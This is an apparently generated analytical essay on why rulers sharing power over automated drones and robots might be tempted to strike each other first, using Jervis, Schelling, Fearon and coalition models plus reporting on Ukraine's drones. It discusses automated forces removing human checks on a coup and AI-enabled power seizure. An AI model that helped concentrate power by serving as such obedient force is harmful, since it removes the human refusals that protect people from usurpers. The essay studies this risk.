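# First-strike incentives inside a ruling group that commands automated forces

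## Ruling groups, first strikes and automated forces

A first-strike incentive is a reason to attack a rival before the rival attacks. During the Cold War, strategists applied the idea mostly to nuclear states, each afraid that the other would destroy its missiles on the ground. The same fear can arise among a few people who govern a country together, if each has enough force to arrest or kill the others.

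Suppose three people rule a state, and each can give orders to armed drones and ground robots, and to the programs that run gates, cameras and telephone lines. One of them becomes suspicious because a colleague has moved some of his drones closer to the capital without explaining why. She could ask him about it, leave the city, or order her own machines to attack him at once. If he is plotting against her, waiting may get her killed, but if he isn't, attacking would kill a partner for no reason and show the third ruler that she is willing to do so.

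Members of ruling groups had reasons to strike each other first long before automated forces existed. Part of what held them back was that a plot needs people. A general who wants to arrest a colleague has to win over officers, and any of them may refuse or warn the intended victim. Forethought, a research organisation, argues that advanced AI could remove the need for such supporters. If it does, and if the machines also act within seconds, a suspicious ruler would face fewer obstacles to striking her colleagues. They would also face fewer obstacles to striking her, which may matter more to her. Whether rulers would fear each other more as a result is an open question. No ruling group has yet commanded a fully automated force, so the evidence has to come by analogy from models of mutual fear, struggles among human rulers and surprise attacks with drones.

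A junta is a small group that rules a state together, usually with command of its armed forces. A coup is an illegal attempt by people inside the state to seize power by force or the threat of it, and one member of a junta can mount a coup against the rest. A first strike is the opening attack by one member on the others. The victims may still have a loyal regiment, a radio station or a day to organise. A first strike that leaves them unable to hit back is a disarming strike. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate effectively after an enemy's first strike.

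An attack is preemptive if the attacker thinks the other side is about to strike, and preventive if she expects the other side to grow stronger and would rather fight now than later. A suspicious ruler might believe that her colleague plans nothing this year and still want to remove him before he takes charge of next year's robots. Good evidence that he isn't about to attack would weaken her reason for a preemptive strike but do very little to weaken her reason for a preventive one.

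### The security dilemma

Both fears can arise even if no one is wicked. Herz (1950), in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, described a predicament that he thought human societies had faced since the dawn of history. When groups live side by side with no higher authority over them, each worries that the others will attack, dominate or destroy it. Each gathers power to be safe, which makes the others less safe and leads them to prepare for the worst. Since no one in such a world ever feels entirely secure, the cycle continues. Herz wrote of a dilemma "of men, or groups, or their leaders", so the idea applies to more than states.

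*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, by the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), explains when the dilemma is severe and when it is mild. Jervis gives the example of Britain, which needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such navy also threatened every state with a coast to raid or trade to cut off. The dilemma is milder within a country, where a person can put bars on the windows and avoid dark streets without giving anyone but criminals cause for alarm.

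A state's police and courts can keep the peace among ordinary citizens, but they do not reliably do so among the members of a junta, who command them and answer to no higher authority. Quarrels within a junta therefore resemble those between states more than those between neighbours.

The rulers are worse off than states in one respect. Jervis attributes the relative calm of international life partly to states being hard to destroy, whereas "People are easy to kill". A state that can survive a surprise attack can wait to see what its neighbour does instead of acting on the first ambiguous sign. A ruler whose colleague could kill her with a single strike has to choose before she knows what he has chosen. Talking it over may not help. Jervis borrows from Rousseau the story of hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts, while any one of them can run off after a rabbit.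 A hunter who voices doubts about the others makes them doubt him, and everyone becomes more likely to desert.

For Jervis, the strength of the dilemma depends on two conditions. One is whether attack has the advantage over defence. This is partly a question of money (does a dollar spent on defence offset a dollar spent on attack?) and partly one of timing (with existing forces, is it better to strike first or to absorb an attack and retaliate?). In a crisis, the question of timing matters more. When striking first is an advantage, each side also knows that the other is tempted to do it, and the economist Thomas Schelling modelled this mutual fear formally. Even Bismarck, who once likened preventive war to suicide from fear of death, said that no government that thought war inevitable would let the enemy choose the moment.

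The other condition is whether anyone can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. A line of forts cannot march into a neighbour's territory. Weapons that rely on surprise, on the other hand, are in Jervis's judgement almost always offensive. Much equipment falls in between. The suspicious ruler can dig a bunker without frightening anybody, but the armed drones that guard her residence can also fly to her colleague's, and he has no way to see from the outside which use she has in mind. Jervis combined the two conditions into four "worlds":

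| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Defensive preparations look like offensive ones** | Doubly dangerous: even those who want only to keep what they have behave like aggressors | A dilemma remains, but all sides may be able to feel secure at once |
| **Defensive preparations look different** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible; preparations give warning | Doubly stable |

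If automated forces make a junta more dangerous, they do so by pushing it towards the top left corner of Jervis's table, where attack has the advantage and cannot be told apart from defence. Jervis knew of no case that fitted that corner completely. Europe before 1914 came close because statesmen and generals believed that whoever moved first would win quickly. Trenches and machine guns proved them wrong, but only after the belief had made war more likely. Mistaken beliefs can also reduce the danger. Jervis thought that the 1950s, when both superpowers relied on vulnerable bombers, would have been more hazardous if leaders had understood how exposed the bombers were. No ruler has any experience of turning an automated army on a colleague, so rulers would have to guess whether such a strike would work, and they could be wrong in either direction.

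### What the claim assumes

The argument that automated forces would increase the fear inside a junta depends on four assumptions, and one can accept some of them and doubt the rest.

1. The forces are fast. They act and react at machine speed, which means in seconds or less, too quickly for a person to decide each step.
2. They obey one person. No officer, operator or technician stands between the order and the attack who could refuse, stall or warn the victim.
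3. One strike can reach all the rivals at once.
4. The rivals cannot answer in time.

Fast automated forces do not in themselves give a ruler a reason to strike a colleague first, because the colleague's defences may also be automatic and able to detect and shoot down an incoming swarm within seconds. Speed is dangerous when it shortens the victim's time to respond by more than it shortens the time the attacker needs, or when it leaves a frightened ruler no time to check whether an alarm is false.

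When a plot needs officers, rumours leak, so a ruler who hears none has weak evidence that nobody is plotting. If a colleague can plot alone with obedient machines, hearing no rumours gives her almost no evidence that he is not plotting. She can also plot more safely herself, and he will realise this.

When there are three rulers instead of two, it matters whether an attacker can strike all her colleagues at nearly the same time. If she kills only one, the bystander, a member she has not yet attacked, can still take a side. The bystander has just learned that she attacks colleagues, which is a fair reason to join the other side. Her first strike may therefore leave her with a more determined enemy than the one she killed.

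The prospect of retaliation could remove the incentive to strike first. Jervis observes that although there is no real defence against nuclear weapons, they produced something equivalent to a world in which defence has the advantage, because an attacker expects the victim to destroy him in turn. Submarines made this possible because they are so hard to find. Jervis adds that the pressure to shoot first depends on where a weapon is vulnerable. An owner has reason to use bombers early if an enemy can destroy them on the runway, but not if the enemy can destroy them only after take-off. For a ruler, the equivalent vulnerabilities include her own body and her means of giving orders. Even if her drones are safe inside a mountain, they are useless if they need a command from her and she is dead.

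### Separate forces and a shared force

A ruling group can control automated forces in two ways. Each member may command a separate force, with one controlling the army's drones, another the interior ministry's robots and a third the palace guard. Or the members may share a single force, in which case the outcome of a conflict among them depends on whose orders it follows.

If three rulers each command their own automated force, a first strike by one against another is a fight, however short, and Jervis's questions apply almost unchanged. Can one ruler's drones reach another's hangars before the drones there take off? Would hardening the hangars be cheaper than building more drones? Each ruler can scatter their machines and hide some of them, and so may keep a second-strike capability.

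If the rulers share one automated force, a first strike may not lead to a fight. The attacker can change the passwords or cryptographic keys that identify a valid commander, which locks out the other two rulers, and then order the machines that had been guarding them to arrest them. They cannot retaliate, because the whole force now obeys the attacker.

A shared force also makes joint authorisation easier than it would be with separate forces. Under this safeguard, the command system requires several people to approve an order before the machines carry it out. As long as the rule holds, nobody can strike alone, but members then have to worry that whoever maintains the system might get round it. Jervis's problem of telling defence from offence still arises. A member may sensibly ask for emergency access in case someone kills the other two, but a usurper would need the same access.

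Real arrangements could combine divided and unified control. Three forces may each have their own commander, but if one office supplies software updates to all three, whoever controls that office may in effect control them as a single force.

### How far armed forces are automated

The war in Ukraine gives the clearest public view of military automation in 2026, and most of the machines it shows work under close human control. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) gives an eyewitness account of a test of a small attack drone that dozens of Ukrainian units already use. A pilot steered it, picked out an old car as the target, waited for a red flash that meant the drone had locked on, and let go of the stick. The drone then flew itself into position. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company makes the drone, contrasts machines that decide in microseconds with human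 control that takes "minutes, hours and sometimes days". He has a commercial interest in that comparison, but the drone's onboard computer does already fly the last 500 metres without a pilot.

Machines are taking over soldiers' work on the ground and, as Livingstone (2026) reported in February in *'We don't have infantry'*, increasingly hold Ukraine's front line. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) describes three aerial drones and two ground vehicles, all controlled by human operators, killing a five-man Russian squad near Dobropillya with no infantry present. Supply runs are far more common than firefights. UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* counts 31,398 ground-robot missions for supply and evacuation in October. Most such vehicles have a remote driver, but some are starting to drive themselves. A Ukrainian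 regiment let AI drive a robot along a supply route of about 20 kilometres that soldiers had scanned with a laser. The software handled 93% of the way and a person drove 1.4 kilometres, according to UA.News' *A Ukrainian ground drone carried out its first combat mission*. *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map* (Mukhina, 2026) notes that the crew were free to watch for mines and Russian drones during the run. The regiment calls the run a world first. The manufacturer of a system that drove a 17-hour front-line route also claims a world first, but *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route* (Katola, 2026) reports that in November the company had said only "maybe" about its earliest combat mission.

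Military ambitions run well ahead of current practice. One Ukrainian corps wants unmanned systems to replace about a third of its front-line troops by the end of 2026, according to Reuters reporting in Mint's *Unmanned frontline*, which adds that limited mobility and production will keep human soldiers essential for many tasks. UNIAN's *The world's first unmanned combat mission* describes an operator who runs ground robots from a basement less than ten kilometres from the front, and a platoon commander who can lose three or four vehicles in a week. In the same article, Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, says that AI can automate part of the chain that leads to a strike, but that complete autonomy is not the goal. It is much harder to judge from outside how much armies rely on software agents, which are programs that plan and act over many steps without a person.

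Automated forces already provide some of the speed, but their obedience to one person is still hypothetical. Pilots choose the targets, crews scan the routes and mechanics keep the vehicles running, so a plotter would have to win over or deceive some of them. He might need fewer people than before, since the Ukrainian regiment hopes eventually to have one dispatcher oversee several robots. Conditions would also be easier than on the front line, because his people could map the city streets at leisure and his targets would be colleagues whose addresses he knows.

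## Schelling's model of mutual fear between two armed parties

Schelling (1960) opened the chapter on surprise attack in *The Strategy of Conflict* with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and finds an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar simply leave. But the burglar may suspect that the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder expects *him* to shoot, and either suspicion gives him a reason to fire first. The householder can reason in the same way. Schelling had nuclear powers in mind, but he pointed out that business partners who could each run off with the firm's money face the same problem if they distrust each other. So do criminals under police pressure. The gang may kill a member to stop him from talking, and he may talk because he fears that they will kill him. A junta resembles these partnerships more than it resembles the householder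 and the burglar, since its members gain from working together as long as none of them turns on the others.

### Whether fear can feed on itself

Two years earlier, in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) had asked whether rational people could fall into this trap. He wanted to know whether a temptation too small to make either side attack could grow, as each worried about the other's worry, until both attacked. He modeled this mathematically in several ways, and in the simplest models the temptation did not grow.

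Schelling began with a list of probabilities: the chance that player B wants to attack, the chance that B thinks A wants to, the chance that B thinks A thinks B wants to, and so on. Multiplying them together in the right way gives an overall chance of attack. But nothing in the situation determines the later probabilities, so A has to guess each one separately, for as long as A has the time and stamina.

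In Schelling's model, peace is worth 1 to each player, a successful surprise attack is worth 0.5 to the attacker and −0.5 to the victim, and a simultaneous attack is worth 0 to both. Each player therefore prefers peace to a successful surprise attack. Schelling then added a chance that each player attacks even when he shouldn't, because he is irrational, because he has misjudged his own interests, or because somebody launches the force by mistake. Both players know these chances exactly.

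If each side has a 20% chance of attacking by mistake, holding back is worth 0.64 to a player and attacking is worth 0.4, so both hold back. Each can see that a 20% risk isn't enough to make the other attack deliberately, so their fear of each other adds no danger. If the chance is 80% on each side, both attack at once. With these payoffs, the danger stays equal to the original chance of a mistake as long as that chance is below 50%, and war is certain above that.

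Suppose one player is reliable and the other is not, with chances of 20% and 80%. The reliable player has the motive to strike first, because he is afraid of the unreliable one, so he attacks. The unreliable player would have preferred peace (0.46 against 0.4), but he can see that the other is about to attack, so he attacks too.

Schelling also let the players take many turns, and found the same all-or-nothing result. If every turn carries a small chance of an irrational attack, the risk accumulates over all the remaining turns. Once the total for either player passes the limit, whoever moves first attacks immediately. For example, a hypothetical ruler who thinks her colleague has a 5% chance of attacking in any given year, and who looks fourteen years ahead, faces a total risk of 51%, which on Schelling's payoffs is a reason to strike this year.

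A player can sometimes avoid mutual attack by making himself less dangerous. Suppose that the steadier player has a 20% chance of attacking wrongly and the other has a 60% chance. The steadier player does better by attacking, and the other knows this, so both attack and get 0. If the steadier player were unable to launch a surprise attack, he would have no reason to attack and the other would have no reason to forestall him. He could then expect 0.08, which is low but better than 0. Schelling concluded that such a player should visibly reduce his own ability to surprise the other, or even pay to improve the other's warning system. He compared this to two distrustful partners who each put a padlock on the firm's vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him. In a junta, a ruler might do something similar by giving her colleague's guards a live view of her drone hangars.

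Fear escalates when people act on nerves instead of calculation. If a householder facing an armed burglar becomes more likely to shoot as he becomes more frightened, and the burglar can see him trembling, each man's fright increases the other's. Schelling thought a committee could behave similarly if its members had different thresholds for voting to attack and chance decided who attended. A greater danger of being attacked would then make a majority for war more likely, which would increase the danger to the other side.

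In the version of the model closest to automated forces, each player is a single decision-maker who calculates carefully but relies on an imperfect alarm. The alarm can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or mistake a seagull for an attacking plane and set off a "retaliation" against someone who has done nothing. For a given budget, making one of these errors rarer makes the other more common. A player who thinks an attack has become more likely will sensibly make his alarm more sensitive, which raises the chance that he attacks by mistake. This puts his rival in more danger, so the rival makes the same adjustment. Depending on the numbers, the adjustments may shrink until the process settles or grow until one player attacks. In some cases, a rival's sensitive alarm also gives a player a reason to be more careful, because the rival is harder to surprise and a mistaken attack on him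 would do the attacker more harm.

Both players would be safer if they agreed to make their alarms less sensitive. But Schelling saw that such an agreement would be hard to enforce, because an alarm's sensitivity depends largely on how long a side will wait to be sure it is under attack, which outsiders cannot observe. A violation that mattered would result in war, and by then it would be too late to enforce the agreement.

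Software makes this difficulty worse. A number in a program sets how much evidence a ruler's guard drones need before they treat an approaching vehicle as an attacker. Her colleague can count her drones but can't see that number. She can lower it in a moment after a bad night, with no officer to question the order. A joint team could inspect the program, but the rulers would also need to know that nobody had changed it since.

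### The critical probability

The critical probability is how likely a member must think an attack by a rival is before striking first becomes the better choice. It depends on how the ruler values four outcomes:

- *v*: peace continues;
- *w*: she strikes a colleague who was not about to attack;
- *s*: he strikes her while she is waiting;
- *b*: both strike at once.

Let *p* be the chance, in her judgement, that he is about to attack. Waiting gives her *s* with probability *p* and *v* otherwise. Striking gives her *b* with probability *p* and *w* otherwise. Striking is the better choice when

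*p* × *b* + (1 − *p*) × *w* > *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *v*

Gathering the terms, this becomes *p* × (*b* − *s*) > (1 − *p*) × (*v* − *w*), and so

*p* > (*v* − *w*) / ((*v* − *w*) + (*b* − *s*))

The right-hand side is the critical probability, as long as *v* is greater than *w* and *b* is greater than *s*. Here *v* − *w* is the loss from attacking a peaceful colleague by mistake, and *b* − *s* is the loss from failing to attack a hostile one. Schelling gave the same comparison in a footnote, as a ratio of the two losses.

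The figures below are invented, and only the differences between them matter. In the first column a coup is slow and its victims have time to organise. In the second, a fast disarming strike leaves them almost no chance.

| | Slow coup | Fast disarming strike |
|---|---|---|
| Peace (*v*) | 50 | 50 |
| Striking an unready colleague (*w*) | 30 | 45 |
| Waiting while he strikes (*s*) | 20 | 2 |
| Both strike (*b*) | 25 | 25 |
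| Critical probability | 20 / (20 + 5) = 80% | 5 / (5 + 23) = about 18% |

Suppose the ruler thinks there is a 30% chance that her colleague is about to attack. If coups are slow, waiting is worth 41 to her and striking 28.5, so she waits. If strikes are fast, waiting is worth 35.6 and striking 39, so she strikes. Faster weapons change her decision even though her colleague has done nothing different and she trusts him no less.

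In the second column, neither ruler wants to attack for gain. A ruler who was sure that her colleague was peaceful would leave him alone, because 50 is better than 45 (if she killed him, she would lose a useful partner and frighten everybody else). Yet if each thinks there is a 20% chance that the other will attack, both strike, and each ends up with 25 instead of 50. If *w* were higher than *v*, say 55, she would strike even if she were certain that he was harmless. Reassurance can therefore help when a ruler is frightened, but not when she prefers to rule alone.

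In this example, an automated force lowers the critical probability to 18% by making a strike both easier for the attacker and deadlier for the victim. Either change alone would lower it much less. If a strike became easier (*w* rises to 45) but no deadlier, the critical probability would fall only to 50%. If it became deadlier (*s* falls to 2) but no easier, it would fall to about 47%.

Much also depends on what happens when both rulers strike at once, which is hard to guess. The table sets *b* at 25 because it assumes that each ruler would have a fair chance of surviving. But if two fast strikes could cross in the air and kill both rulers, *b* might be as low as 2, the same as *s*. Striking would then give a ruler no protection against a colleague who was already attacking, so fear alone would give her no reason to strike. Two nuclear powers that can each retaliate after any attack are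 in a similar situation.

### When the rulers don't know each other's fears

In Schelling's simplest models, both players know exactly how dangerous the other is, so fear does not grow. Members of a junta don't know this about each other. They may not know what their colleagues want or how easily they are frightened. This uncertainty can let fear spread even among people who calculate correctly.

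Suppose each ruler believes there is a 10% chance that a colleague is greedy and will strike in any case, and a 10% chance that he is jumpy, with a critical probability of 8%. Otherwise he is ordinary, with a critical probability of 18%, as in the second column of the table. A jumpy ruler faces a 10% risk from the greedy type, which is above his critical probability, so he strikes. An ordinary ruler therefore faces a 20% risk, which is above hers, so she strikes too. A 10% chance of greed thus makes war certain, even though both rulers will usually be ordinary. If coups were slow and the ordinary critical probability were 80%, the risk would stop rising at 20% and ordinary rulers would not strike.

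Schelling accepted that the householder and the burglar could informally agree not to shoot, provided that each knew the risk the other posed. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) thought it far-fetched that two states that both preferred peace would fail to reach it if coordination were their only problem. He also noted that Robert Powell, another political scientist, had argued in 1989 that rational adversaries would not fall into Schelling's spiral.

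Reassurance is less useful when each side is unsure what the other wants. In the fast column, a ruler who intends to strike gets 45 if her colleague stands down and only 25 if he strikes too. She therefore has a reason to tell him that she is peaceful, just as a peaceful ruler would, and he knows it. He would learn more if she did something a plotter would be unwilling to do, such as sending her drones out of the capital, provided he could check that they had gone.

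### Fearon's condition for a stable division

Fearon asked why rivals go to war when war is costly and there is always some way of dividing the prize that both would prefer to fighting. Part of his answer is that they may have a commitment problem, meaning that neither can make a promise not to use force that the other can rely on. He illustrated this with two gunslingers. Each would most like to kill the other by stealth, but prefers living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot the other in the back. Expecting to meet repeatedly doesn't help. In many repeated dealings, people keep their word because the other side can punish them later, but a gunslinger who kills his rival faces no later punishment from him.

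Two rivals, A and B, compete for a prize worth 1. Under a peaceful agreement, A's share is *x* and B's is 1 − *x*. A wins a fight with probability *f* if A strikes first and *g* if B strikes first. Fighting reduces A's payoff by *a* and B's by *c*, in the same units as the prize. Fearon assumed that the rivals are risk-neutral, so they value a 50% chance of the whole prize as much as half of it for certain.

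1. If A attacks, A can expect *f* − *a*. A will keep the peace only if *x* is at least that much.
2. If B attacks, B wins with probability 1 − *g* and can expect 1 − *g* − *c*. B will keep the peace only if 1 − *x* is at least that much, so *x* can be no more than *g* + *c*.
3. A value of *x* that satisfies both exists only if *f* − *a* is no larger than *g* + *c*. Rearranged, this is *f* − *g* ≤ *a* + *c*.

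The gap between A's chance of winning when striking first and A's chance when struck first must be no larger than the two sides' combined costs of fighting.

Suppose two sides dispute a prize worth 1, and each would lose 0.15 by fighting, whoever wins. If each side wins 55% of the time when it strikes first and 45% when it is struck first, the gap of 0.10 is smaller than their combined loss of 0.30. Striking first is worth 0.40 to either side, so any agreement that gives each at least 0.40 will hold. If the chances are instead 95% and 5%, the gap is 0.90 and striking first is worth 0.80. An agreement would have to give out 1.60 to keep both sides peaceful, but there is only 1 to share. If both attack at once with even chances of winning, each can expect only 0.35. Both would do better with half the prize in peace, but neither can trust the other to settle for it.

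When the two sides are equally matched, split the prize evenly and have the same costs, Fearon's quantities can replace *v*, *w*, *s* and *b*, and the critical probability becomes 1 minus the gap divided by the combined costs. If the combined costs are 0.30, the critical probability is 67% at a gap of 0.10, 33% at 0.20, about 3% at 0.29 and zero at 0.30. Fear can therefore put rivals in serious danger some way before Fearon's condition fails, since even a slight suspicion of attack would alarm a ruler whose critical probability is 3%.

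Fearon doubted that the extreme case explains many wars. Even in July 1914, when European leaders exaggerated the advantage of striking first, he did not find them reasoning that one side would always want to attack. He observed that such reasoning would have been odd, because they had all lived at peace with the same weapons until then. He thought it more plausible that a first-strike advantage makes other disputes harder to settle by leaving fewer workable agreements. With combined costs of 0.30 and a gap of 0.25, for example, A's share has to lie between 0.475 and 0.525. Two rulers quarrelling over something they can't easily split, such as command of the police, might find no workable agreement in that range.

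Schelling's argument based on 1914 is less reassuring for a junta that has just acquired automated forces. Its members may have lived together peacefully for ten years, but during that time a coup still needed officers.

Fearon also traced preventive war to a commitment problem. A declining state knows that its rival will be stronger next year and will then demand more. The rival would like to promise restraint to avoid being attacked while it is still weak, but nothing would hold it to that promise later. The declining state attacks to avoid the peace it would later have to accept, even if it doesn't expect the rival ever to attack. Powell (2006) found the same basic mechanism in preventive wars and in preemptive attacks that come from a first-strike advantage. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the problem to states competing over AI.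 The first country to build a superintelligent AI might gain a decisive advantage over the others, so they would have little reason to trust the promises it made beforehand. Promises from a ruler who is about to take charge of next year's robots would be hard to trust for the same reason.

### When a share is worth almost as much as the whole

Fearon's risk-neutral rivals value the second half of the prize as much as the first, and real rulers may not. If the prize is enormous, a ruler with a third of it already has more than she could ever use, and would gain very little by killing her colleagues for the rest. This is a good objection to greed as a motive for killing them, but it does much less to remove fear as a motive.

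Suppose that ruling alone is worth 100 to a ruler, sharing power is worth 99 and dying is worth 0. A first strike either kills the victim or fails, in which case the victim kills the attacker and rules alone. If both strike at once, each has an even chance of being the survivor. These numbers are again invented. The critical probability then depends on how reliable the strike is:

| Chance that a first strike succeeds | Value of striking a peaceful colleague | Value of waiting while he strikes | Critical probability |
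|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60 | 40 | about 80% |
| 90% | 90 | 10 | about 18% |
| 98% | 98 | 2 | about 2% |

A ruler would not attack a colleague she knew to be peaceful in any of these rows, because even a 2% risk of death outweighs the last 1 point. If sharing power were worth only 50, she would attack him in every row. The enormous prize therefore removes greed as a motive. But as the strike becomes more reliable, she needs less suspicion to attack, and with a 98% success rate a 3% suspicion is enough. She attacks because she has a great deal to lose and he is able to take it from her.

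The same preference for safety can also make fighting less attractive. Fearon distinguished several meanings of an offensive advantage. One is that the attacker's chance of winning goes up, and only this creates the gunslingers' problem. Another is that total victory or total defeat becomes likelier than a stalemate, which may make those who care mostly about survival *less* willing to fight. A ruler unsure whether her machines would work would have good reason not to use them. She would have much less reason to hesitate if a strike were nearly certain to succeed, or if a colleague seemed likely to strike first.

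The objection also depends on what the rulers want. Extra money and comfort stop being useful fairly quickly, but a ruler who wants the country to follow her religion, or can't bear to have an equal, may find a third of the power far less satisfying than all of it.

### Whether a stronger attack could leave rivals better off

Bressler, Trager and Dafoe offer a different challenge in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*. They accept that war becomes more likely as attack gains the advantage, but argue that the two sides' welfare need not keep falling. In their model, welfare follows a U-shape. Rivals do best when defence is very strong, worst when neither attack nor defence has a clear advantage, and somewhat better again when attack is very strong. A version posted in October 2024 makes the same claim and had not been peer reviewed at the time.

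The model has two identical states. In every period, each decides how much of its resources to spend on arms and then whether to attack. During peace, they share the disputed issues equally and keep paying for arms. In a war, one state is eliminated and gets 0 from then on. The winner takes the loser's resources and all the disputed issues, and with no rivals left it needs no more arms. The offensive advantage is the ratio of defending to attacking forces that gives each side an even chance of winning. At a ratio of 3, a defender needs three times the attacker's arms for an even chance.

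As the balance shifts from defence towards attack, each state has to spend more on arms to deter the other. Eventually no amount of arms is enough to deter an attack, and they fight. Beyond that point, as long as attack has the advantage, increasing it further helps because states spend less on arms, as who attacks starts to matter more than who has the larger army, and because wars are shorter. In the most detailed version of the model, a war is a series of operations that can each end in stalemate. Deciding a war takes an average of eleven operations if defenders have a tenfold advantage, two if the sides are balanced and 1.1 if attackers have a tenfold advantage. Bressler and colleagues point to Japan's century of civil war, which ended after armies learned to take castles with siege cannon and three warlords in succession unified the country. They add that commanders have often expected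 a quick victory and instead fought bloody wars that lasted years, and that strong defence is still the best situation.

The model doesn't describe rulers who can kill each other very well, though it may be reasonable for a territory whose inhabitants go on living under another government. It treats a state's utility as equal to its resources, so elimination is an income of 0, and a 50% chance of everything is as good as a certain half. With the figures used earlier, two rulers who share power have 99 each. After a quick war that uses few resources, one has 100 and the other is dead. Their total has fallen from 198 to 100, and no plausible saving on drones makes up for that loss.

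One of the situations that Bressler and colleagues model is a security dilemma, in which both sides prefer peace but each would attack if it expected the other to. Peace and mutual attack are then both stable. Their welfare calculation assumes that the states choose peace, but frightened rulers might instead attack each other, which is the outcome that Schelling worried about. The model also doesn't allow for a war that destroys both sides, which two fast automated forces might bring about.

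None of this matters if war costs so much that a state would prefer peace even to certain victory, because such a state never attacks. They call this the Pyrrhic victory condition and suggest that many countries may meet it today because of nuclear weapons. A ruler who is content with her share might meet it too, if killing a colleague would ruin the economy or cause a revolt. An automated force that could take the capital in ten minutes and then police the streets would remove some of those costs.

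The U-shape makes more sense for people outside the ruling group, whom the model does not include as separate parties. For them, a coup that ends within hours is usually better than a civil war between evenly matched armies. Whether they are still better off ten years later depends on who won, and Bressler and colleagues acknowledge that a bad regime is harder to remove once it has no rivals.

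## When three rulers hold each other in check

Schelling and Fearon mostly considered two rivals. In a junta of three, a member who attacks one colleague also has to deal with the other, and this can keep all three alive even if each would prefer to rule alone. The economists Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin modelled this kind of restraint in *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (2006), which they published in 2008 as *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*. They followed it with *Do Juntas Lead to Personal Rule?* in 2009.

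### Power of 3, 4 and 5

In the model, everybody knows how much power each member has. Any group with more than half the power can eliminate everyone else. The survivors can then eliminate one another in the same way, by a majority of the remaining power, and nobody can make a binding promise to stop. Each member wants above all to stay in the group, and after that to have a larger share of its power, so he wants his colleagues eliminated as long as he survives.

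Suppose the commander of the palace guard has 3 units of power, the interior minister has 4 and the army chief has 5. The total is 12, so it takes more than 6 to remove anyone. No member can manage that alone, but any two can. They might form three plots:

- The army chief and the minister remove the guard commander. The army chief now has 5 of the remaining 9 units, which is a majority, so he removes the minister.
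- The army chief and the guard commander remove the minister. The army chief has 5 of the remaining 8 and removes the guard commander.
- The minister and the guard commander remove the army chief. The minister has 4 of the remaining 7 and removes the guard commander.

In every plot, the weaker partner would be the next victim. That partner foresees this and refuses to join, so all three rulers survive without needing to like or trust each other. The minister even has a selfish reason to look after the guard commander's health, because if he died of a heart attack, the army chief would have a majority over her.

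In this model, two members are safe from each other only if they have exactly equal power, which is rare. Otherwise, the stronger can remove the weaker. Acemoglu and colleagues concluded that three-person juntas should be more common than two-person ones.

Not every group of three is safe. If the army chief had 8 units instead of 5, he could remove both of the others by himself. If the guard commander acquired more robots and rose from 3 units to 4, he would be equal to the minister. Together they could remove the army chief with 8 of the 13 units, and neither would have a majority afterward. An even balance between two members is therefore dangerous for the third.

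Great strength can also endanger a ruler. If a fourth ruler with 10 units joins the original three, the total is 22. He wants a partner, but anyone who joined him would be at his mercy afterwards. The other three have 12 units between them, which is just enough to kill him, and they are safe together once he is dead. A ruler who is about to take charge of most of the country's robots might worry that his colleagues could have both a reason and a brief opportunity to act against him before the robots arrive.

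Stronger defences make two rivals safer from each other, but they can make a third person less safe. Suppose that removing someone takes more than 60% of the power, perhaps because a palace is easier to defend than to attack. The army chief and the minister have 75% between them, so they could still remove the guard commander. The army chief would then have only 56% of the remaining power, too little to remove the minister. The minister therefore no longer has a reason to refuse to help remove the guard commander, who loses his protection.

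### How much surprise it takes

In the 3-4-5 junta, it makes no difference who strikes first. The following extension is an illustration, not part of Acemoglu and colleagues' work. Suppose an attacker who catches his victims unprepared fights as if he had *m* times his real power. If *m* is 1, surprise gives no advantage, and if *m* is 2, it doubles his strength.

| Attacker | Power | Others' combined power | *m* needed to beat both at once | *m* needed to beat one while the other stays out |
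|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army chief | 5 | 7 | more than 1.4 | none |
| Interior minister | 4 | 8 | more than 2 | more than 1.25 against the army chief, none against the guard commander |
| Guard commander | 3 | 9 | more than 3 | more than 1.33 against the minister, more than 1.67 against the army chief |

Once *m* exceeds 1.4, the army chief can remove both colleagues without a partner. The minister can do so once it exceeds 2, and the guard commander once it exceeds 3. The junta held together because plotters needed partners and the partners refused. Above 3, nobody needs a partner, so the three no longer restrain each other.

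The trouble could start well before that. Suppose *m* is 1.5. The minister and the guard commander know that the army chief could now kill them both. Together they have 7 units against his 5, so they could remove him first. In the original model, the guard commander would refuse, because the minister would turn on him afterwards. Now refusing might also get him killed. If he joins her, he has some chance of surviving the next round, since his 3 units would count as 4.5 in a surprise attack and beat her 4. The army chief can foresee this, so he has a reason to strike before they do.

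Each ruler also has two colleagues to fear instead of one. If she thinks each colleague has a 10% chance of attacking, independently of the other, the chance that at least one will attack is 19%. That is just above the critical probability of about 18% in the earlier example of fast strikes.

Nobody knows how large *m* would be for automated forces. Surprise works well against a human garrison partly because soldiers sleep and go on leave. Robot guards don't, so they might be harder to surprise, and *m* might stay close to 1. But *m* would be very large if a software flaw disabled every guard robot at once, or if one ruler could change the keys to a shared force.

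### The bystander in a three-person duel

Acemoglu and colleagues' majority rule counts a bystander against the attackers unless he has joined them. In a real coup, a bystander has to decide quickly what to do. If the army chief attacks the minister, the fight is 5 against 4 while the guard commander watches, and 5 against 7 if he helps her. If he waits until she is dead, he faces the army chief alone, with only 3.

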